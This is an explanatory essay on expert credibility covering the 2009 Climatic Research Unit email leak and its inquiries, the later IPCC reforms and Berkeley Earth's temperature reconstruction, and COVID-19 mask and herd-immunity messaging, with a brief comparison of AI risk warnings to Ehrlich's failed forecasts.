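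Now suppose that experts have in the past warned about more of the safe technologies, around 60%. A warning is then only 1.5 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't. There are 570 false alarms and 45 correct warnings, so the chance that a given warning is correct is 45 in 615, or about 7%.

In this example, the false alarms halve the probability to 7%, which is still above the 5% it started from. A poor record can make a warning worthless, but it could push the probability below 5% only if experts were more likely to warn about safe technologies than about dangerous ones. Whether 7% is low enough to ignore depends on how severe the harm would be and how much precautions would cost, which this calculation doesn't include.

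These numbers are only illustrative, and the starting probability matters more than the ratio. Someone who starts at 0.1% ends at about 0.3% or 0.15%, and will find the warning unimpressive either way. Much of the argument about "doomers" is probably a disagreement over the starting probability. The calculation also covers only the experts' credibility, since Ehrlich's record has no bearing on whether an argument about AI is sound.

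### Whether the books belong with AI

The ratio should fall from 3 to 1.5 only if the old warnings are evidence about the people giving the new one. Like Ehrlich, some AI safety experts start from fast-rising curves, expect disaster within years or decades, and call for governments to act before the evidence is complete. Ehrlich's main error was to underestimate how people would adapt, and AI safety experts could repeat it if they assume that companies, courts and governments won't respond as systems become more dangerous.

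AI risk differs from resource scarcity in other respects. A copper shortage raises the price of copper, which gives people a financial incentive to relieve it. The AI market mainly rewards more capable systems, and rewards safety only where failures are visible and costly to whoever caused them. If the first serious failure were irreversible, nobody could learn from it.

Ehrlich lost to Simon because technology advanced faster than Ehrlich expected. Many warnings about AI assume that technology will advance very fast, so someone who agrees with Simon about food and metals has less reason than most to expect AI to stall. Simon would probably have answered that human ingenuity will also make AI safe, and that may be true, but falling metal prices are weak evidence for it.

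It also matters who is giving the warning. Ehrlich was a butterfly specialist forecasting harvests, while many of the people warning about AI build it or study it. That makes them more like Franck's group in Chicago, who warned about their own invention and guessed fairly well when the American nuclear monopoly would end. But critics and supporters of AI warnings can each choose the precedent that suits them, so neither comparison settles much. The two books are a good reason to distrust forecasts that set a date for disaster and leave out adaptation, including any about AI, but they are a poor guide to whether a new technology is dangerous, since neither was mainly about one.

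## What did the 2009 email leak do to trust in climate scientists?

The 2009 email leak cost climate scientists some trust, mainly among American conservatives, but public belief in global warming had begun to fall months earlier. Unlike Ehrlich, who lost credibility because his forecast failed, the climate scientists got into trouble over emails they had sent each other, and their measurements of global warming held up.

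### The leak and the inquiries

On 17 November 2009 an anonymous visitor to The Air Vent, a blog sceptical of climate science, announced the release of files copied from a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit (CRU). The 160 megabytes included more than 1,000 emails and 3,000 other documents, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010). By 20 November, 17 days before the United Nations climate summit opened in Copenhagen, newspapers around the world had reported the leak, which critics called "Climategate".

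CRU had only three full-time academics, but it compiled one of the main records of global land temperature. Its director, Phil Jones, and his colleague Keith Briffa had helped write the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments.

Three British inquiries followed. A House of Commons committee held one day of hearings and reported in March 2010. The university set up the other two. A panel under Lord Oxburgh examined CRU's published papers, and a review under Sir Muir Russell, a retired civil servant, examined how the scientists had behaved. Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) examined the accusations in the most detail in *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*. They offered no opinion on whether CRU's science was right, but found that its scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt.

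### "Hide the decline"

In the most quoted email, sent in November 1999, Jones told colleagues that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" of adding thermometer readings to several temperature curves, in one case "to hide the decline". Skeptical Science's *Mikes Nature trick hide the decline* explains that the decline was in the growth of trees at some northern sites. Many critics took the email as an admission that the world was cooling, although Jones wrote it a year after the warmest year then on record.

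Thermometer records cover only about the last 150 years, so climatologists estimate earlier temperatures from natural records such as tree rings. They measure the width and density of the rings, work out how these varied with temperature in years with thermometer readings, and apply that relationship to older wood. Briffa's estimates, based on density, matched the thermometer readings well from the late nineteenth century until about 1960. After that, the readings rose while the estimates fell. Researchers call this mismatch divergence, and at the time of the leak they could not fully explain it.

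Jones was preparing a graph of temperatures over the past 1,000 years for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization statement. He cut off Briffa's curve at 1960 and continued it with thermometer readings, so the line kept rising. "Mike" was Michael Mann, an American climatologist who had combined the two kinds of data in a 1998 paper in *Nature*.

Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian who runs the blog Climate Audit and had spent years trying to check such work, called the trick "the deletion of inconvenient data". His objection is much stronger than the one about global cooling. If tree rings didn't reflect the warming after 1960, they may also have failed to reflect warm periods in the Middle Ages. A graph that leaves out the mismatch makes the distant past look better understood than it is.

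Jones explained that "trick" meant a good way of doing something, and even Lord Lawson, a prominent critic, accepted this. Jones argued that the tree-ring estimates were wrong for recent decades, when thermometer readings were accurate, so leaving out the faulty estimates gave a truer picture. CRU had not kept the problem secret. Briffa had described it in *Nature* in 1998, and *On the 'Divergence Problem' in Northern Forests* (D'Arrigo, 2007) reviewed the evidence on it two years before the leak.

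The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee sided with Jones, calling the phrase shorthand for discarding data that scientists knew to be wrong. Russell and colleagues did not object to cutting a curve short or joining two kinds of data, but they found the graph "misleading" because neither it nor its caption made clear that Jones had done so. Their judgement is better, because someone seeing the cover of a short annual statement could not be expected to know about a technical paper from the year before. Russell and colleagues did not find the IPCC's 2007 report misleading, because it discussed divergence openly.

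McIntyre wrote in Climate Audit's *The Original Hide-the-Decline* (2014) that the inquiries' exoneration of Jones and Briffa on this point was "totally undeserved".

### Requests for data

The emails about freedom of information were harder to defend. From January 2005 British law gave the public a right to request information held by universities. A month later Jones wrote that if two of his critics heard about the law, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone". In May 2008 he forwarded colleagues a request from David Holland, a member of the public, for correspondence about the IPCC report. Twenty days later he asked Mann to delete any emails with Briffa about that report. In December he told another colleague that about two months earlier he had "deleted loads of emails".

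Critics concluded that CRU was hiding data that would fail a check. The university answered that more than 95% of the raw station data was already available from an American archive, and that some national weather services had supplied data on condition that CRU not share it. Jones also believed that many of the people requesting data only wanted to discredit him. Some of the requests do look like a campaign. The university logged seven requests about CRU from the start of 2007 to mid-2009, then about 60 in five days in July 2009. One sender forgot to fill in a template and asked about agreements with "[insert 5 or so countries that are different from ones already requested]".

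Russell and colleagues tested the main accusation by downloading station data from public sources and calculating their own temperature trend. The trend hardly depended on which stations they used or whether they adjusted the readings. They later released their code, which is on the University of East Anglia's page for *The Independent Climate Change Email Review* (2010). The MPs added that two American agencies, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, had reached similar results with their own methods.

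CRU had little to hide, but Russell and colleagues still found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness" among both the scientists and the university. In the first formal request, for example, a man asked which weather stations CRU had used. The university referred him to two huge public archives without telling him which stations to look for. It promised him the list only after he appealed, and took about another six months to send it. Russell and colleagues concluded that such responses had helped to provoke the flood of requests in 2009.

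Nobody properly settled whether Jones or his colleagues broke the law. Russell and colleagues found "clear incitement to delete e-mails" but no evidence that anyone had tried to delete information already requested. That finding seems generous, given that Jones had circulated Holland's request less than three weeks before he asked Mann to delete emails on the same subject. The deputy information commissioner said the university had not handled Holland's requests as the law required, but the six-month limit for prosecution had passed.

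The MPs noted that most climate scientists did not publish their raw data and code at the time, so CRU was following common practice, but they thought the practice should change. The committee's chairman said in UK Parliament's *Climate science 'must become more transparent'* (2010) that governments were going to spend trillions of pounds based on this research, so its quality had to be beyond reproach.

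### Keeping papers out

In July 2004 Jones wrote to Mann about two papers he disliked. He said that he and Kevin Trenberth, who were leading a chapter of the next IPCC report, would keep them out "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". One of the papers, by Ross McKitrick and Patrick Michaels, argued that economic development around weather stations accounted for much of the recorded warming on land. It put the true rate at 0.11°C a decade or less, instead of 0.27°C.

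Jones told the Russell review that he had written the email on the spur of the moment. He also said the paper was plainly wrong, because such a low rate on land would contradict the ocean and satellite records. The first two drafts of the chapter did not mention the paper, but the final version did, and it explained why the chapter's authors disagreed with it. Brian Hoskins, who had checked how the authors dealt with criticism, said the whole team made such decisions. Russell and colleagues cleared Jones of misusing his position, though they said the team might have rejected the paper too easily.

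Jones had also tried to put pressure on a journal. In 2003 *Climate Research* published a paper claiming that recent warmth was not unusual for the past thousand years. Jones wrote that he would have nothing more to do with the journal until it got rid of "this troublesome editor", who had accepted the paper. None of the paper's four reviewers had recommended rejecting it, but the publisher later admitted that the journal should have asked for revisions. The Russell review decided that Jones's reaction was understandable and did not amount to undue pressure. It had taken advice from the editor of *The Lancet*, a medical journal, whose evidence suggested that such fights are common in contested fields.

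These findings are mostly about what happened, but the public could also read in the emails what Jones had intended. He failed to keep the McKitrick and Michaels paper out of the IPCC report, and the IPCC's procedures deserve more credit for that than he does.

The scientists were also sometimes cautious in private. In 2006 Briffa urged a colleague not to "over egg the pudding" when describing the temperatures of the last 1,300 years. They spoke differently in private mainly about their critics and about sharing data, and they did not privately doubt that the world was warming.

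### Objections to the inquiries

In *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for a group critical of climate policy, the sceptical writer Andrew Montford argued that all three inquiries were hurried, had unclear terms of reference and were not independent enough of the people they were investigating. He had a point, since the MPs were racing to finish before a general election and the university had appointed the other two panels to investigate its own staff. The leaked emails were also a tiny fraction of those on the server, and the Russell review tried to examine the rest but largely failed. These problems don't affect the Russell review's test of the temperature record, which anyone could repeat with public data.

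Some of the scientists' allies had been just as harsh at first. Soon after the leak, the environmental writer George Monbiot called for Jones to resign. After the Russell review appeared, Monbiot (2010) wrote in *Filth and Fury* that on balance he had been wrong and Jones should keep his job, "but only just".

### Who trusted the scientists less

The best evidence on American opinion comes from two national surveys, one of 2,164 adults in late 2008 and one of 1,001 adults around New Year 2010, about six weeks after the leak. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compares the two and includes some figures from May 2011.

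| Share of US adults who | Late 2008 | January 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think global warming is happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Think humans are the main cause | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| Are worried about it | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| Trust scientists as a source on it | 83% | 74% | 76% |

In January 2010, only 29% of adults had heard of the emails, and about 25% had followed the story at least a little. Of those who had followed it, 53% said it had made them trust climate scientists less, 43% said it had made no difference and 5% said they trusted them more. The story also made 47% of this group more certain that global warming was not happening. So about 13% of all adults trusted scientists less because of the story, and about 12% were more certain that there was no warming.

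The leak reduced trust mostly among conservatives. Among people who had followed the story, 80% of conservatives trusted scientists less because of it, compared with 9% of liberals. A strongly individualistic outlook predicted a loss of trust even better than conservative politics did. These figures are rough, since only about 250 people answered the questions on the emails.

We also don't know how many of the 13% had trusted climate scientists to begin with. Respondents reported how the story had changed their minds, and someone who had always thought global warming was a hoax could sincerely answer that he now trusted scientists even less. The 13% therefore can't be compared directly with the nine-point fall in trust. Even after that fall, more people trusted scientists on global warming than trusted weather reporters (56%), President Obama (51%) or the mainstream media (36%).

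*Climategate Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists* (Maibach, Witte and Wilson, 2011) reports an online survey of weathercasters from January 2010. It found that the story had weakened many weathercasters' belief in global warming, and the story may have reduced their trust in climate scientists too. Most American adults watched local television news, and many trusted its weather reporters on global warming, so forecasters could have passed their doubts on to viewers who had never heard of the emails.

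The leak may have mattered much less outside the English-speaking world. *Learning the lessons of Climategate* (Raman and Pearce, 2020) reviewed 184 articles, reports and other items about its effects, almost all of them from English-speaking countries. The paper quotes a 2010 *Nature* editorial saying that the affair had done "huge damage" to the reputation of climate science. The American figures suggest less damage, at least among the general public.

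### Other reasons for the fall in concern

Gallup had already detected a decline in belief in the spring of 2009, before the leak. The leak may have deepened it, as Leiserowitz and colleagues think, but several other things were happening at the same time.

The recession is a strong candidate explanation. American unemployment rose from 6.6% in October 2008 to about 10% at the end of 2009, and people who are worried about their jobs tend to worry less about other things. Protecting the environment, illegal immigration and crime also fell in the public's priorities, even though there had been no email leak about them. The survey team cites work by the economists Kahn and Kotchen, who found that concern about the environment fell where unemployment was high. For most of 2009, newspapers also ran only about a third as many stories on global warming as at the peak in 2007.

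Political leaders were also giving their supporters clearer signals. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a climate bill, and climate change became part of the fight between the parties. The sociologist Robert Brulle and colleagues later combined 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that the state of the economy and cues from political leaders had the largest effects on concern about climate change. This fits the partisan pattern in the response to the emails, since conservatives who had already heard politicians call the threat exaggerated had more reason to believe the worst about the scientists.

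Jon Krosnick, a pollster at Stanford, thought the weather was a better explanation than the leak. In Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that Climategate has had limited impact*, he says that people noticed cooler temperatures and concluded that warming might have stopped, and that scientists were "overreacting" to the leak. He relied on a 2009 survey and 30 years of experience, and had no new measure of trust in scientists. The timing also fits his theory poorly. December 2009 was cold and snowy in much of the United States, but several polls found a decline in November, which was the country's third-warmest November on record. Brulle's group found that extreme weather had no effect on national opinion.

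### How opponents used the emails

Opponents of climate policy could use the emails whatever the inquiries concluded. Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists. Several books soon presented the emails as proof of a hoax. Jones and Mann received death threats, and Jones later said he had thought about suicide.

The most important legal challenge was to the US Environmental Protection Agency's formal finding, on 7 December 2009, that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding gave the agency (EPA) the legal basis to regulate them. Ten petitions asked the EPA to reconsider, and several relied heavily on the emails. The petitioners, who included Texas, Virginia and the coal company Peabody Energy, argued that the EPA had relied on IPCC reports and that the emails made those reports untrustworthy. The EPA examined the emails,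 concluded that they did not change the scientific evidence, and rejected the petitions in July 2010. It won in a federal appeals court in 2012.

The Copenhagen summit opened on the day of the EPA's finding and ended without a binding treaty. Delegates talked about the emails a good deal, but the emails are hard to blame for that outcome. On 15 November, two days before the files appeared, Obama and other leaders meeting in Singapore had already accepted that Copenhagen would not produce one. The American climate bill had stalled in the Senate, which limited what Obama could promise. At the summit, governments mainly fought over who would cut emissions, who would pay and how anyone would check. The summit's short accord still cited "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C.

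## How did climate science repair its standing, and how far did it succeed?

After the email leak, climate scientists released more of their data and the IPCC tightened its rules. A physicist who had doubted the temperature record also rebuilt it and got the same result. These remedies addressed the faults the leak had exposed, but their effect on American opinion is hard to detect. A record share of Americans now see solid evidence of warming, yet the share who blame people for it has barely moved in a decade. In February 2026 the US government revoked the finding that had let it regulate greenhouse gases.

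### Releasing the station data

CRU had promised some countries not to share their weather readings. In December 2009 the Met Office, the British weather service, published readings from more than 1,500 stations and began asking other countries for permission to release the rest. In June 2011 the information commissioner ordered the university to hand over data it had already shared with an American colleague. A month later the university published readings from more than 5,000 stations, nearly everything it had. It left out 19 Polish stations because Poland refused permission, but released data from Trinidad and Tobago over that country's objection.

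The release dealt with the complaint about withheld evidence, but it made little difference to the science, since the Russell review had already reproduced the warming trend from public data. It also came 20 months after the leak, and partly because a regulator ordered it, so it isn't evidence of how critics would have reacted if CRU had been open from the start.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

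In January 2010 the IPCC admitted a serious error in its 2007 report. The report had said that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" if warming continued at the current rate. The next sentence contradicted this, saying that they would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The IPCC cited a report by the conservation group WWF. The areas seem to come from a 1996 paper on all glaciers outside the polar regions, which gave the date as 2350.

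The IPCC keeps a record of every comment that reviewers make on its drafts, so outsiders could trace how the mistake survived. *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by the InterAcademy Council, which national science academies had set up, found that six experts had read the first draft of the section without criticising it. On the second draft, one reviewer pointed out the contradiction, and the authors later noted that they had "missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer cited research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing, but the authors replied that they could not get hold of the papers. India's government, commenting on the summary for policymakers, called the conclusion "very drastic" and asked for a reference or a deletion. The authors cut back the text in the summary, but the claim stayed in the chapter.

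The IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, made things worse. When a paper from India's environment ministry questioned how fast the glaciers were melting, he dismissed it as "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC expressed regret for its own claim about the melting.

### New rules for the IPCC

Pachauri and the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, asked for the review in March 2010. Its committee of 12, under the economist Harold Shapiro, took evidence from more than 400 people and finished in about four months. The committee examined the IPCC's procedures, not its science, and judged the process successful overall.

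Some of its criticisms concerned workload. Reviewers had sent 90,000 comments on the drafts of the 2007 report, more than the authors could answer carefully. Its more serious criticisms were that the authors who covered the effects of climate change had expressed "high confidence" in some claims with little evidence and in others too vague to refute. A statement that warming will affect some crops, for example, deserves high confidence but is almost no use to a farmer.

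The IPCC adopted many of the recommendations in 2010 and 2011, though not all of them in full.

| Problem | New rule | What it left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups of authors expressed uncertainty in three different ways | All authors rate their confidence by the amount of evidence and how well it agrees, and give probabilities only where the evidence allows | Readers still have to interpret two scales, one for confidence and one for likelihood |
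| The IPCC was slow to deal with reported errors | A fixed procedure for checking reported errors and publishing corrections | It catches mistakes only after publication |
| The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy | Leaders, authors and review editors declare their interests to the IPCC | The declarations are confidential |
| Nobody could take major decisions between annual meetings | An executive committee | The committee has no independent members, although the reviewers had asked for three |

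The InterAcademy Council had objected to the double scale. It pointed out that instead of expressing very high confidence that rolling two sixes is extremely unlikely, one can simply say that it is extremely unlikely. It also cited research showing that people misjudge probabilities when they see only words such as "very likely". The new guidance made the authors more consistent, but that did not necessarily mean readers understood them.

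The reviewers also warned that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility". They offered no measurements to support this, and the 68-country survey described earlier found that few people object to advocacy by scientists. The warning is still sensible for the IPCC, because governments with opposing policies must all accept its summaries.

No mistake in the IPCC's two later rounds of reports has become as notorious as the glacier claim. The new rules may have helped, but authors may also have taken more care because they knew hostile readers would check every line.

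### A critic rebuilds the temperature record

The most persuasive check came from outside the field's leadership. In 2010 Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to test sceptics' complaints about the land temperature record. Muller had publicly criticised Michael Mann's graph of past temperatures. The Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation, whose founder had made part of his fortune in oil, gave $150,000 of the project's funding. The Charles Koch Foundation's *Foundation Statement on Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature Project* (2017) says its grantees keep full control over their findings.

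Sceptics mainly suspected that climatologists had picked unrepresentative stations, relied on badly sited ones, mistaken the heat of growing cities for a warming climate, and added warming when they adjusted the data. Physics Today's *Earth's land surface temperature trends* (2013) explains how the new method used by Muller's team addressed these suspicions. Earlier groups had used at most about 8,000 stations, mainly those with long records. Muller's team could also use short and broken records, which gave it about 40,000 stations.

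When a station moves from a town square to a windy hill, its readings might drop by 1°C overnight. The earlier groups would compare the station with its neighbours and adjust its record to remove the drop. Berkeley Earth's software instead cut the record at the drop and treated the pieces as separate stations. *A new release from Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature* (2012), a post by Steven Mosher and Zeke Hausfather on Judith Curry's blog, reports that the software cut 36,866 records an average of 3.9 times each, which left 179,928 fragments.

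The team then treated each monthly reading as a sum of four parts:

reading = global land average + effect of location + station offset + local weather

The effect of location covers latitude and altitude. The offset is the amount by which a fragment reads consistently too warm or too cold, for example because the thermometer is beside a wall. Local weather should average out to about zero over long periods and large areas. The software therefore calculated the global averages and offsets that made the squared weather term as small as possible, repeating the calculation until the results stopped changing. Because every fragment has its own offset, a sudden jump between two fragments can't show up as a change in climate.

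The result closely matched the three existing records, including CRU's. In *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, Muller (2012) reported that land temperatures had risen by about 1.5°F (0.8°C) in 50 years. His team got the same result from rural stations alone. It also compared stations rated good with those rated poor by the sceptical blogger Anthony Watts and his volunteers, and found no bias that mattered. The team put its data and code online.

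Muller went further and attributed almost all the warming since the 1750s to people. His argument was that the temperature curve matched the rise in carbon dioxide better than it matched solar activity, world population or simple mathematical curves. That argument is much weaker than the work on temperature, since two rising curves can match for many reasons, and Muller conceded that the match did not prove causation. In 2007 the IPCC had made a smaller claim, that people had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, but had supported it with far more physics.

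### Whom Berkeley Earth persuaded

Muller changed his mind, though he had been less sceptical to begin with than the headlines suggested. In a 2004 column attacking Mann's graph, he had already written that he was concerned about global warming. He remained sceptical of much else. Among the exaggerations he still rejected, his 2012 article listed the claim that Himalayan glaciers would melt by 2035, which the IPCC had withdrawn two and a half years earlier.

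Watts had visited the team, helped it choose stations and promised to accept its result "even if it proves my premise wrong". He turned against the project once early results confirmed the warming, according to Carbon Brief's *Sceptics make BEST U-turn as study indicates warming* (2011). He first criticised those results for using only Japanese stations, but the claim was false and he apologised. He then objected that Muller was seeking publicity before peer review, a fair criticism that a scientist at the US National Climatic Data Center also made. Watts still did not accept the main results after they passed peer review at a new journal.

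Other sceptics made concessions more quietly. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that Richard Lindzen, a climatologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in an email that it was nothing new that temperatures had risen since 1950. Judith Curry, a climatologist who had joined Muller's team, accepted that carbon dioxide warms the Earth. *After Climate Research, Physicist Richard Muller Says "Call Me a Converted Skeptic"*, from the National Association of Scholars, quotes her as saying that the issue was whether human activity or natural variability was "dominating". The project helped to settle whether the land was warming, but its critics kept arguing about the cause.

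Mainstream climatologists learned little from the result. RealClimate (2012), a blog by climate scientists, called it odd that Muller had announced in a newspaper what they had known for almost two decades. No national poll seems to have measured whether Berkeley Earth changed ordinary people's minds.

### Trust since 2011

Few pollsters have asked the same question about climate scientists year after year, but the existing surveys do not show a steady recovery. Stanford researchers found that the share of Americans who trust what scientists say about the environment fell from 75% in 2020 to 67% in 2024 (The Japan Times, 2024). In 2023, Pew Research Center found that 63% of Americans thought climate scientists understood the causes of climate change very or fairly well, and only about a third thought these scientists understood very well whether it was happening.

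The gap between the parties is much larger than any of these changes. In 2016 Pew found that 70% of liberal Democrats had a lot of trust in climate scientists to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change, compared with 15% of conservative Republicans. Newer surveys mostly cover views on climate change rather than on the scientists, but they show a similar divide.

| Share of US adults who | Survey | All | Democrats | Republicans |
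|---|---|---|---|---|
| See solid evidence of warming | Muhlenberg College, fall 2025 | 77% | 94% | 52% |
| Say warming is mostly due to human activity | Pew, March 2026 | 48% | about 75% | 21% |
| Want more US climate policy | Pew, March 2026 | not reported here | 87% | 31% |

The first row comes from the Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025), which recorded its highest figure since the survey began in 2008. The second comes from *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*, by NCSE, an American group that defends science teaching. It notes that the parties have been at least 46 points apart on this question since 2016. The third comes from Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

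Opinion has moved in climate scientists' favour on some questions. The share of Americans who think the news exaggerates global warming fell from 41% in 2025 to 32% in 2026, the lowest since 2006, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026). But 71% of Republicans still thought the news exaggerated global warming, and the share of Republicans who were worried about it fell to 6%, a new low.

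### Reform or warming

Warming itself explains recent polls on climate change better than the reforms do. A record share of people believe the world is warming, which they can partly judge from the weather and the news. But Pew found that the share who believe people are the main cause, which depends far more on taking scientists' word for it, has largely not changed in a decade. If the reforms had restored trust in scientists, that share should have risen too.

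The comparison is rough because different pollsters asked the two questions. Trust in scientists also fell after 2020 for reasons unrelated to climate, which could have hidden a benefit from the reforms. Brulle's group found no effect of extreme weather on national opinion up to 2010, so it may take many hot years, or reporting about them, to change people's minds.

Climate scientists' forecasts have also held up. In 2019 Hausfather and colleagues found that 14 of 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 were consistent with measurements, after allowing for actual emissions and other influences on the climate. Changes in procedure could not have given the field this record, and a bad record would have damaged the field however open it had become.

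### Did the field learn too little?

Raman and Pearce argue that the reforms did not address the underlying problem. In their view, the emails became a scandal because both sides treated climate policy as a question science could settle. Advocates said the consensus required action, so critics only had to damage the consensus. The Russell review treated openness largely as a technical matter of releasing data and explaining it better, and the public was still expected to receive the facts and trust them. The IPCC still puts physical science first. In its 2013 and 2014 reports, the volume on physical science received much more media attention than the one on cutting emissions, which gave the public more to debate.

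Curry criticized how scientists treated doubt. She argued after the leak that they had united against critics instead of engaging with them, and that the IPCC's search for consensus discouraged its authors from reporting disagreement. The InterAcademy Council had shared part of this worry, warning that authors can give too much weight to their own views and asking them to document that they had considered others.

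In *10 years on* (2019), the NASA climatologist Gavin Schmidt responded to this kind of soul-searching. He wrote that scientists had settled the disputes in the emails by "plodding along in normal science mode", always in favour of the mainstream view. He added that record heat, fires and floods had since made outright denial less convincing, and that the public argument had moved on to how to cut emissions.

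Schmidt is right about the science, and the polls support him on what changed the debate. But his reply doesn't answer Raman and Pearce, who never claimed the science was wrong. If the argument is now about solutions, it concerns costs and fairness, which a consensus on physics can't settle. Curry's complaint is harder to judge. The IPCC could report disagreement more fully, but sceptics' objections to the temperature record have been heard, and Berkeley Earth found the main ones mistaken.

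### The endangerment finding

The EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health had survived the challenge over the leaked emails. In July 2025 the Department of Energy published a report that played down the dangers of climate change. The energy secretary had chosen its five authors, including Curry and Ross McKitrick, whose paper Phil Jones had once promised to keep out of an IPCC report. The EPA cited their work the same day when it proposed to revoke the finding.

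More than 85 climate scientists wrote a rebuttal of over 400 pages, arguing that the report used evidence selectively and misrepresented research. The US National Academies reviewed the science and concluded that the evidence for the original finding had become stronger since 2009. The department disbanded the group, but the EPA still revoked the finding in February 2026.

By then the EPA had stopped relying on the report. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post that supports the repeal, quotes a court motion in which about 20 states and their allies say that a federal court found the group had violated transparency laws. They say the EPA then dropped the report and brought in a new analysis from "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". The agency's main argument was that the law gives it no power to regulate vehicle emissions,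 but it also used the new analysis to argue that regulating them would be futile. The states defending climate rules were now accusing the government of hiding its data and methods, as sceptics had accused climatologists of doing in 2009.

The scientists' rebuttal, the court's ruling or both may have helped push the report out of the final rule. The EPA's lawyers also had a reason to prefer legal arguments, because if judges agree that the agency has no power to regulate greenhouse gases, a later president can't restore the finding by citing better science. In August 2026, Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) complained that the appeals court had still not set a timetable for the main arguments.

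Between 2010 and 2026 the evidence for warming grew stronger and the field became more open, yet the EPA went from defending the endangerment finding to revoking it. The change of president explains this far better than any change in scientists' credibility. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the extra air pollution from repealing standards for cars and power plants would cost about $780 billion, on top of the harm to the climate.

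Even where trust follows party, regaining credibility can matter to people outside the opposing party and to those loosely attached to it. In the Muhlenberg survey, 80% of Americans with no party saw solid evidence of warming. Pew found that nearly half of Republicans and right-leaning Americans under 30 think their country is doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of Republicans over 50. The younger group may come to agree with the older one as they age, and one survey can't show whether they will.

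## What cost public health experts their authority during COVID-19?

Public health experts damaged their credibility during the COVID-19 pandemic, most clearly when they chose what to say based on how they wanted people to behave. Their mistakes don't explain the whole fall in trust, though. American Democrats and Republicans heard the same experts, but by 2022 only Republicans had much less confidence in scientists than before the pandemic.

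Public health experts had a harder job than climate scientists. They were advising on a virus nobody had known about before December 2019, and their advice could determine within days whether people went to work, school or a funeral. Some of it had to change as they learned more. The first big dispute, over masks, involved changes of this kind, but also statements chosen for their effect on the public, which are a very different matter.

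### Masks

On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. Mediaite's *Dr. Fauci Admits Feds Initially Misled About Face Masks* quotes him as writing that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching coronavirus", but that communities would be at risk if health workers couldn't get them. Nurses have more use for masks because they spend all day near sick people and know how to fit them, but the tweet didn't explain this, so people had to work out for themselves why masks would help health workers and not the public.

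Anthony Fauci, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, became the best-known American expert of the pandemic. On 8 March he said on the television programme *60 Minutes* that there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask". CBS News (2020) reported that the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were also telling healthy people to wear masks only when looking after the sick. On 3 April the CDC reversed its position and recommended cloth face coverings in public.

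The CDC said recent studies had found that many infected people had no symptoms and could spread the virus unknowingly. In June, Fauci said the original advice against wearing masks also reflected health experts' worry about a shortage for medical staff, according to The Hill's article *Fauci*. Critics took this as an admission that he had lied.

Fauci had been more open than the critics acknowledged. When the interviewer in the March interview asked whether wearing masks could lead to a shortage, Fauci replied, "Exactly, that's the point," according to the transcript in FactCheck.org's *Outdated Fauci Video on Face Masks Shared Out of Context*. He also seems to have believed that masks did little for the wearer. PolitiFact found that he had said so about shop-bought masks as early as 31 January.

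The defence based on new evidence is only partly right. Dean Winslow, an infectious disease physician at Stanford, told FactCheck.org that in early March officials did not yet know that people without symptoms could spread the virus. But Fauci had told reporters on 31 January that such people were spreading it. The new evidence in the following weeks showed how often this happened.

Adams presented a decision about rationing masks as a fact about whether they worked. Officials could have said that masks might help a little, that hospitals needed the medical ones and that a scarf was better than nothing. Of the seven causes of lost credibility, the mask advice comes closest to a gap between private and public statements. Officials did mention the shortage in public, but they let people think the advice rested on the science alone.

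### A figure that followed the polls

Fauci's estimates of herd immunity are a clearer case of steering. A population reaches herd immunity when so many people are immune that each infected person infects fewer than one other, so the outbreak shrinks. In the simplest model, the share who must be immune is:

threshold = 1 − 1/R0

R0 is the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. The herd immunity threshold is about 67% if R0 is 3 and 80% if it is 5.

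Early in the pandemic Fauci, like most experts, put the herd immunity threshold at 60% to 70%. By December 2020 he was saying up to 85%. He explained the change to *The New York Times*, in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. He had said 70% to 75% when polls found that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When that share rose to 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit." He believed the true range was 70% to 90%, but he refused to say 90% because it might discourage people.

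The blog DNA Science argued that Fauci was right to raise his estimate because more transmissible variants raise R0 and therefore the herd immunity threshold. A few days after the interview, Fauci said he had worked from a comparison with measles, not from polls, according to KTVU's *Fauci claims herd immunity numbers were 'guestimates,' settles on 75-80%*.

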